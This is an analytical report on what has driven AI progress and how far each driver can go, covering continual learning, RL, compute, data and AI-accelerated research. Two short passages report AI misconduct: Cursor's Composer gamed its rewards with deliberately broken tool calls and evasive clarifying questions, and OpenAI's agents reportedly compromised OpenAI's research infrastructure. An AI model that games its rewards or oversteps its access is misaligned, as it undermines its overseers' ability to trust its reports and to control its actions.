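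The same model can answer these questions easily with the passage in its context, so for a single page, providing the text in context still works much better than training on it. SEAL is also slow to train, because testing each candidate list requires fine-tuning a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing only a few weights at a time. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model uses very few for each token. For each new fact, training changes only the 500 slots that the model uses most heavily for that fact relative to ordinary pretraining text. In the two-weight example, this would mean leaving *w*₁ alone because task A depends on it. The model learned at least as many of the 1,000 trivia facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, compared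 with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), also found little forgetting after adding such slots to already pretrained models. These results are promising, but they concern small sets of facts and don't show whether a model could absorb a year of work or learn a skill this way.

In test-time training, the model keeps training on a text while it reads it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step that compresses what it has just read into some of its weights. Pretraining optimizes the starting weights so that the model performs well after these steps. To protect older knowledge, each block of the network that changes also contains a part that stays fixed. At 128,000 tokens, the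 method was 2.7 times as fast as a standard transformer. However, the model returns to its original weights for each new text, so it doesn't accumulate knowledge from one document to the next.

*Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of learning systems that update at different rates, replacing the usual division between short-term and long-term memory with a range of speeds. The paper reports that Hope, a design built on this idea, improves continual learning and reasoning over long texts. It describes forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network has to discard something to make room for new information.

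Richard Sutton, the RL researcher, is much more optimistic. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview with him and the co-founder of his new company, he says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. During training, this algorithm keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, so that the network always has fresh ones to learn with. The algorithm mainly addresses a problem other than forgetting, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new after long training.

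Both views of forgetting can be partly right. The network in the two-weight example forgot even though it had enough capacity for both tasks, and a better training method could prevent that. A network with no spare capacity would have to forget something to learn a new task, whatever the training method. How close large language models are to that limit is an open question, and a claim made in an interview is weaker evidence than a demonstration on one of these models would be.

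### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training signal also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RL. When they compared models with the same score on the new task, those trained with RL had kept their older abilities almost intact, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal.

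A small experiment shows the likely reason. A network labels images of digits, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number. If the network already tends to label a 4 as "4", RL rewards that label and the network changes little. Supervised fine-tuning trains it towards whatever labels the examples contain, perhaps "0" for every even number, which forces a large change for no benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of this change, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the network forgot on a second task, recognising clothes (R² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71).

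RL is not uniquely good at limiting forgetting, since supervised fine-tuning caused even less when the researchers chose the labels to keep the change in the model as small as possible. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that RL causes less forgetting in language models, but shows with a simplified model that supervised fine-tuning can cause less when the starting model has only one typical way of responding.

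*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares methods on two kinds of change that a deployed model would face, and no method handled both. In the first test, models had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia while keeping the facts that hadn't. Ordinary RL did this better than the other methods that retrain the weights. In the second test, models had to use a company's annual report to predict whether its shares would rise, a task where even a good prediction is often wrong. RL made models worse at this, for both past and future years, because it reinforced lucky guesses. A form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version did well on the share prices but badly on the changed facts.

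### Learning from users

The coding company Cursor already updates a commercial model from use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its current Composer model.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept the model's edits.
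3. It updates all the weights by RL.
4. It tests the new version for regressions and, if the results are good, releases it.

In a test with live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are modest gains reported by the company, but they come from real work, unlike the results of laboratory experiments on forgetting.

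The model also learned to game the rewards based on its users' reactions. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Later it began deferring risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and fixed the rewards. Without monitoring, a model that updates itself could drift far from its intended behavior before anyone noticed.

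All large developers do a slower version of this when they release new models. They can train a new model on recent text and on tasks where the last one failed, and it forgets little because they mix old material with the new. Instead of starting from scratch, a developer can continue pretraining an older model, as the Apertus team did. But retraining gives every customer the same model, and it won't teach that model how a particular office works unless the office hands over its records, and then only months later.

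### How the gains grow with experience

For pretraining, RL and longer thinking, researchers have plotted performance against compute over several factors of ten. The evidence for continual learning is much thinner:

| Source | Amount of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | Up to 128,000 tokens of one text | Loss improves with length as it does in a standard transformer |
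| *Self-Adapting Language Models* | 1 passage, then 200 | Gain shrinks from 14.3 to 11.1 points |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Six years of company reports | Best method reaches about 62% on future years, from about 50% |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 series of tasks, 521 million tokens | 47.7% of assignments passed, with no memory-free comparison |

Only the first row is based on a proper curve, and it measures text prediction in 3-billion-parameter models. Its range is also short, about the length of a single RL attempt in Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6. The last row covers far more experience, but the agent did the tasks in one fixed order, so its score can't show how much it learned along the way. A forecaster would want to know how much better an agent gets at a job after a day, a month and a year, and these experiments don't come close to measuring that.

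### Whether progress depends on it

Continual learning explains very little of past progress. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the leading models got better because developers trained new ones, and as far as is publicly known, each model's weights stayed fixed while people used it. Gains from retraining are already counted under pretraining, data and RL. Memory outside the weights explains some of agents' recent progress on long tasks, and much of their progress on ARC-AGI-3. It can't explain better results on most older benchmarks, which consist of single questions.

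That record doesn't settle whether future progress depends on learning after release. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that learning on the job will be the next big breakthrough, because so much valuable work happens only once and can't be rehearsed in an RL environment. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulator of it, which they call the big world hypothesis, so an agent has to keep correcting the approximation it learned in advance. Beren Millidge was asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. He named poor generalisation combined with a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought this outcome unlikely.

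Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the opposing view, that long contexts and frequent retraining may be enough. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, since a model with fixed weights learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human player. Models have also improved quickly at mathematics and programming without any lasting learning after release.

A million tokens is not much experience, however. A person reading 250 words a minute would get through that many in about 50 hours, little more than a working week. People keep improving at a job for far longer than that, and much of what they learn is hard to put into notes. Compaction can fit more experience into the context, but only if the model keeps the right information, and the experiment with Mistral Large suggests that some models do this badly.

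The disagreement therefore comes mostly from having different kinds of work in mind. Retraining has worked well for tasks that developers can simulate and that are much the same everywhere, such as fixing software bugs, and there is little reason to expect a lack of continual learning to change that. Patel's case is stronger for jobs that depend on one organisation's people, history and unwritten habits. More capable models may still manage those jobs with good notes, since Astra benefited much more from its memory than Sol did. Nobody has yet published a test long enough to show whether they can.

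## How much each driver has contributed

Learning after release has added little so far, so past progress has come almost entirely from training compute, better algorithms and data, RL, and longer thinking. These improvements made each other more effective, so how much credit each one gets depends partly on the method used to divide it.

### Shares and Shapley values

On a logarithmic scale, each improvement has a clear share of the total as long as it multiplies effective compute by the same factor with or without the others. The earlier toy example didn't meet this condition, because the new method was worth a factor of 4 in a small run and 8 in a run ten times larger. Together, the method and the larger run raised effective compute by a factor of 80 instead of 40, and there is no way to tell from the data which should get credit for the extra factor of 2.

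One could introduce the improvements one at a time and credit each with what it adds when its turn comes, but the answer then depends on the order. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the credit over every possible order. Two factors have two orders, and four factors have 24. For the larger run in this example, the calculation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 10 + (\log 80 - \log 4)\right] = \log 14.1$$

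| Order | Credit to the larger run | Credit to the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Larger run first | 10× (53%) | 8× (47%) |
| New method first | 20× (68%) | 4× (32%) |
| Shapley value | 14.1× (60%) | 5.7× (40%) |

The Shapley value favours neither order, but the shares it gives still depend on the units. Without logarithms, effective compute rises by 79 units, and the same averaging attributes 54% of that rise to the larger run. The Shapley value also doesn't measure what would have happened without one of the improvements. Effective compute would have reached 4 instead of 80 without the larger run, and 10 without the new method, so most of the gain depended on the run and most of it also depended on the method.

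### Compute and algorithms up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of accounting to pretraining loss, using the formula they had fitted to more than 200 language models released since 2012. According to a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory CSAIL, larger training runs contributed more than better algorithms, and the algorithms' share shrank over time. Besiroglu's preferred explanation is that algorithms kept improving at about the same rate while compute began to grow faster.

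If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Compute itself then accounts for 40% of the progress if it doubles each year, and 61% if it grows fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier since 2020. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded that compute would continue to account for most of the progress as long as budgets grew at least fourfold a year.

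The 61% estimate for compute's share is very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress is 1.5× to 64× a year, which would put compute's share anywhere from 80% down to 28%. The formula also assumes that a method is equally valuable at every scale, so it attributes to algorithms some gains that needed both transformers and large training runs.

The algorithmic share includes better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) credits data with about two-thirds of the combined gain from data and model recipes in small models. If that held at the frontier, the 39% for algorithms would split into about 26% for data and 13% for model recipes. It may not hold, because the paper's largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP.

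### What separates one model from another

Mertens and colleagues instead studied why some models score higher than others on MMLU-Pro. They regressed scores on training compute, release period and developer, then used a Shapley calculation to estimate how much of the variation each factor explained. In the full sample, compute explained 32% of the variation, and 47% came from differences between individual models that the regression couldn't explain. Progress shared by all developers explained only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample.

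In the same regression, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, so that last figure doesn't mean shared progress was small. If every developer adopted an excellent new method on the same day, all their models would improve, but the differences between them would stay the same.

For growth at the frontier, the paper compares the best model of its first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of its last, GPT-4.5. Scores rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Mertens and colleagues attribute more than all of this to compute:

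| Source of the gain | Published estimate | With Epoch AI's compute for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | about 0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The published column relies on an estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ (10²⁷·⁶) FLOP to train. That is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate, and it seems impossible for the time. In early 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ would have occupied all of them for about six months. The figure comes from the website LifeArchitect.AI, whose estimates the paper describes as very uncertain.

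The last column shows the result of using Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and leaving the rest of the regression unchanged. Compute's share falls to about 60%, and the odd finding that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient disappears. This correction is also rough, because Epoch AI inferred its figure partly from benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates and still found compute to be the largest factor at the frontier. But dropping those estimates also removes large proprietary models such as GPT-4.5, so the repeated analysis doesn't show that the result holds for them.

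The contributions are very different for small models. Between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the training compute needed for a score of about 17% fell 50-fold. Scale contributed −1.4, which shared progress (+0.7) and company methods (+0.8) offset. Forecasts of how soon cheap models will match today's best should therefore give algorithms much more weight than forecasts of how good the best models will be.

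The paper uses data up to March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. When Mertens and colleagues added them back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Training or thinking

Reasoning models improve both through RL itself and through the longer answers that RL makes possible. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and used the line to estimate what the model would score if it wrote as little as the older one. He credited RL with the gap between the two models at that length, and longer thinking with the rest of the improvement.

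| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concluded that most of the gain came from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer. Even in its non-thinking mode, the newer model wrote more than the older one, about twice as much by Ord's account. Unlike Epoch AI's even split, Ord's method adjusts for this difference.

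Ord adds RL first and longer reasoning second, so longer reasoning gets the credit for any gain that needed both. The reverse order would start by letting the older model write 30 times as much. Models without this RL training usually gained little from reasoning at greater length, which is why researchers trained them to use it. If the older model gained nothing, RL would get all the credit in that order, and the Shapley value would give longer reasoning exactly half of Ord's 82% share on MATH, or 41%. The older model would probably have gained something, if only from voting among many attempts, so a fair figure for MATH lies between 41% and 82%.

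Ord acknowledges that his straight line must bend as scores approach 0% or 100%, and that he had only one pair of models from one company. He also says that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would matter more. Evidence from that comparison suggests that longer thinking doesn't explain the improvement between generations. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini had needed in April to get a similar score on FrontierMath.

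### Flat loss and rising scores, 2023 to 2025

Published data allow another test. OpenAI's loss on its own code barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 28 points. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The table combines OpenAI's losses with Epoch AI's scores:

| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
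| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 153.8 |

If the base models predicted text about equally well, most of the 28 points must have come from the post-training and reasoning that OpenAI added afterwards. This inference rests on arithmetic on two published series rather than an experiment, but estimates of compute support it. Ho and colleagues' capability scores use nearly the same scale as the ECI, but in different units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and 125.8 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one of their units equals about 23 ECI points. Their estimate of the return to compute therefore converts to about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, and so at most about three times as much as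 GPT-4. The extra compute would account for at most about 4 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Several things could undo the inference from flat loss:

- OpenAI's change of tokenizer may hide an improvement. If the hidden part were 0.05, it would equal two to three times the compute, or about 3 or 4 ECI points.
- The test contains only code. OpenAI could have improved its base models' knowledge or mathematics without much effect on it. 一色 (2025), in *GPT-5.2登場 知識は2025年8月まで刷新、最高性能の“代償”とは*, reports that GPT-5.2's knowledge runs to August 2025, while GPT-5.1's stopped at September 2024. OpenAI had evidently trained on a lot of new text in between.
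- OpenAI may have added material late in pretraining, such as worked solutions, that prepares a model for RL but hardly helps it predict code.
- GPT-5.2's base model may be cheaper to run than GPT-4's. In that case pretraining did improve, and OpenAI used the savings to afford more RL and longer answers.
- Developers can train towards the benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI concedes that it may overrate some models for this reason, and all the scores shift slightly whenever it refits the index.

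None of these looks large enough to make pretraining responsible for most of the 28 points. The second is the hardest to rule out, because OpenAI has published no losses on ordinary text, but Anthropic's data help. Kaplan reported that three successive Sonnet models gained ten points on the company's own index while having nearly the same loss.

Progress also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the ECI began rising faster, so either the April date is imprecise or something else had already started to help. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

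In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the fit can't separate their effects. An index built from the benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration.

Models without reasoning give a rough idea of how much progress there would have been without it. They improved by 6 points a year, and the whole frontier had improved by 8 a year before reasoning arrived. At those rates, a model released with GPT-5 would have gained 14 to 19 points on GPT-4 instead of 24. That leaves only 5 to 10 points for reasoning and RL. This is probably too low for OpenAI, because the older trend depended on growing pretraining runs and OpenAI's main models had stopped growing.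 But models without reasoning may have improved slowly because developers had moved their best people and most of their post-training compute to reasoning models.

### Models built on the same base

The cleanest evidence would come from comparing two releases that share a base model, because any difference between them must come from later training or from how the models are used. However, it is hard to know which releases share one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, claims that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 share a base model, as do Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that the newer model in each pair improved entirely through post-training.

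For the GPT models, this conflicts with OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.5's loss is similar to GPT-4.5's 0.876, according to Mowshowitz, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's is close to 0.819, so OpenAI must at least have continued pretraining between the two models. ChinaTalk gives no source for the Claude pair either, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are also a poor choice because the knowledge cutoff changed between them.

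OpenAI's o1 and o3 make a better comparison. Their losses differ by only 0.002, so their base models were probably the same or nearly the same, yet o3 scores 4.4 ECI points higher. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. The models came out four months apart, so the gain works out to about 13 points a year, almost the same as the frontier's rate in the reasoning era. OpenAI could therefore keep up with the trend during those months without a better base model.

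OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. That increase came with a gain of about 4 points, while Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the pretraining compute is worth about 9. Some of the 4 points surely came from better tasks and algorithms, so the extra RL compute alone contributed less.

### The puzzle of 2026

The pattern reversed in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fit, but the ECI kept rising without speeding up, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's trend line and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

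The two series conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's loss was falling very slowly before, and even seven times that rate is modest. At the new rate, the loss falls each year by about as much as a drop from 0.91 to 0.76. If the lowest achievable loss is between 0.3 and 0.6, that drop is equivalent to a 5-fold to 40-fold increase in effective compute. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, better pretraining would add 6 to 14 points a year. If post-training and reasoning had also kept adding 14 points a year, the index should have risen by 20 to 28 points a year.

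Timing probably explains part of this. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 had lower losses than GPT-5.2, but only about as low as GPT-4.5's in early 2025. The largest drops came with GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model after it, too late to affect the trend that Epoch AI measured up to September. The index also tracks the best model from any company, while the losses are for OpenAI's models alone, so OpenAI could improve faster without raising the index if a competitor was ahead.

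Another possibility is that the gains from RL and reasoning shrank as those from pretraining returned. This would fit Ord's argument that RL gets expensive once it takes up a large part of the training budget. It would also mean that the ECI rose steadily even as the main source of progress shifted from RL and reasoning back to pretraining, and that the next slowdown in pretraining would slow overall progress more than the last one did.

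Alternatively, one of the measures may be misleading. The loss may have decreased mainly for code, or the index may understate the differences between models that answer nearly all its questions correctly. Outsiders would need losses on other text and ECI scores for the newest models to tell these explanations apart.

### Anthropic's faster index

Progress on Anthropic's own index, AECI, did speed up. Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's code and added many internal benchmarks. AECI and Epoch's index share few test results, so their points aren't equivalent.

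METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The finding rests on internal data and staff interviews from August to October 2026, according to Globaia's page of AI progress charts. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Marketplace reported METR's estimate that AI assistance could account for about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is much less certain.

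dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the doubling depends on where the lines go. One alternative has a sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from spring 2026, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major factor.

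The cause of the jump is disputed. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, but kept the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that more training compute was probably another factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in compute too large to repeat. METR's statement about compute is evidence against compute explaining the whole year's progress, though it may not rule out one unusually large training run.

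*nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that on the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. It suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning may explain each company's single speed-up, with Anthropic reaching that scale later. Most people credit RL for the first speed-up and AI coding assistants for the second.

This idea explains why the frontier as a whole didn't accelerate again, since Anthropic only caught up with the pace OpenAI had already set. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed, so the idea requires a long gap between that model and Anthropic's first very large RL runs. That is possible, but Anthropic hasn't published its RL compute.

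Even if AI assistance was the main cause, giving it a separate share would count the same gains twice. AI assistants improve models by finding better algorithms, preparing data or building RL environments, and those gains already count under algorithms, data and RL.

### Estimates by period

The sizes in this table are judgments based on the evidence above. The 2024 to 2025 sizes refer to the 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and August 2025. The drivers can't all be at the top of their ranges at once.

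| Period | Driver | Main evidence | Likely size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2023 | Training compute | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to pretraining loss | About 60% of the gain in text prediction | Medium that it was the largest, low on the share |
| To 2023 | Algorithms and data | The same fit; experiments with small models | About 40%, partly dependent on larger runs | Low |
| 2024 to 2025 | Training compute | Compute estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Up to about 5 points at OpenAI, more at xAI | Medium |
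| 2024 to 2025 | RL and reasoning together | Flat loss; o1 and o3; Anthropic's Sonnet models | About 10 to 20 points | High that they were the largest, low on the size |
| 2024 to 2025 | Data and other post-training | Trend of models without reasoning | Up to about 10 points | Low |
| 2026 | Pretraining, from compute, algorithms and data | OpenAI's falling loss | 6 to 14 points a year once the new models count | Low |
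| 2026 | RL and reasoning | What remains of the ECI's 14 to 16 points a year | Up to about 10 points a year | Low |
| 2026 | Memory and software around the model | Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Large on long agent tasks, small on single questions | Medium |
| All periods | Weight updates after release | Fixed weights in nearly all released models | Close to zero | High |

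## How much further each driver can go

A driver's past contribution is a poor guide to its future contribution if it is about to reach a limit. Scaling up training requires money, chips, electricity and text. RL requires compute and a supply of tasks. Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. Better algorithms require research, and AI systems now do part of it, so algorithmic progress could in principle speed itself up.

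### Training compute

If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI reports, it will be 125 times as big after three years. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would cost about $4 billion, judging by Grok 4's cost and the fall in the price of computation since then. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2029 will cost about $170 billion.

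Revenue has so far grown fast enough to pay for the rising cost of training. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold. If Anthropic slowed to OpenAI's rate, revenue would only just keep pace with the cost of training.

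Electricity and chips may be harder to expand than budgets. If chips do 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, a 2029 training run with 125 times the compute of the largest 2026 run, and the same duration, would need about 46 times the power. If the 2026 run drew one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, the 2029 run would draw 46 gigawatts. Training for twice as long would halve that. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and a site with 125 times that capacity would be equivalent to almost 190 million.

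The supply of text is a less rigid limit. If a developer splits the extra compute evenly between parameters and data, 125 times the compute requires about 11 times the tokens, which would raise Xiaomi's 30 trillion to about 335 trillion. People won't write that much new text in three years, so developers would have to repeat old text, buy private data or use model-written text.

The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that developers could keep improving models without more text. For a model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, putting all the extra compute into parameters would reduce the loss by about 80% as much as splitting the compute evenly between parameters and text. But the model would then have 125 trillion parameters, and each answer would cost 125 times as much. A shortage of text would therefore mostly raise the cost of running models, although this estimate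 uses the formula far outside its tested range.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no evidence of significant limits on training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also has unusual room to scale up, because most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It could use about 70 times as much compute before it reached the trend line.

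### RL compute

Josh You's argument about RL, published by Epoch AI in May 2025 as *How far can reasoning models scale?*, is simple arithmetic. Let a developer spend 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, which is Ord's guess for o1. RL compute grows tenfold every four months, about the pace from o1 to o3, and the total budget grows fourfold a year:

| Months | RL compute | Total budget | RL's share |
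|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 255 | 39% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 404 | impossible |

RL reaches half the budget after eight and a half months. From then on it can grow only about as fast as the budget, so its growth drops from 1,000-fold to fourfold a year.

From o1 to o3, RL compute grew tenfold and the ECI score rose by 4.4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much slower growth in RL compute would reduce capability gains. At that rate, three tenfold increases a year would add at most 13 points. A fourfold increase would add at most 2.6, because it is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

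Counting from o1's full release in December 2024, RL should have caught up with pretraining in August 2025. This fits well with xAI's chart from July 2025, which suggests that it had. A slowdown should have followed, but none is visible. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024.

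The arithmetic is sound, so one of its assumptions must not have held everywhere. Some developers still had room to increase RL compute. By the rough estimate made earlier, Xiaomi's RL used less than half a percent as much compute as its pretraining. Better algorithms and tasks can also produce more improvement per unit of RL compute. And pretraining improved again in 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in RL. The argument limits only how fast RL compute can grow, so forecasters were wrong if they read it as a limit on overall progress.

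Tasks are the other constraint. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Agents could make these environments much cheaper to build, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of the jobs that involved building environments for training or evaluation.

Security has also become a constraint. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, and RL compute fell sharply. In August it restricted its Astra model further. Within a week, compute for models of that class fell by another 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving compute to other models. Such restrictions slow work on the strongest model more than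 they slow research overall.

### The cost of thinking

Ord expects further gains to come mainly from longer thinking, while Epoch AI expects the cost of a given result to fall quickly, by about fivefold a year in one example. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are useful here, because these people have access to the strongest models and decide for themselves how much to use them:

| Agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
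|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, and the later ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Over 250 working days, the October median would come to $600,000. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices, but few employers would pay close to this much for ordinary office work.

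Epoch AI's point holds for tasks that models can already do, and Ord's holds for tasks that have only just become possible. If costs fall fivefold each year, work that costs $2,400 today will cost about $19 in three years. But if people also give agents ten times as much work each year, total spending still doubles annually. In a forecast, the cost of thinking therefore mostly adds a delay. At that rate, a task that is 25 times too expensive when a model first manages it becomes affordable after about two years.

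### How much AI speeds up AI research

There is no obvious physical limit to how much algorithms can improve, and the main question is how fast people and AI systems can find better ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on this. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, efficiency and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

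METR found a greater acceleration in AI progress than it had expected. It explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast for progress to clearly accelerate. Most of the team now accepts that the pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

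The measured acceleration on Anthropic's own index is 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's number is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

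If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI assistance would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% is the least certain number in the assessment, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He adds that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

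Measures of activity give far larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reports that staff in informal polls put their own speed-up as high as 12-fold, and METR treated this as very weak evidence.

An eightfold gain in coding is consistent with a twofold gain in progress. Suppose agents can help with 60% of the work in a project and do that part eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 8, or 0.475, of the original time, so it goes 2.1 times as fast. Even if the agents needed no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI likewise says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of the effort, and that compute may become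 a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

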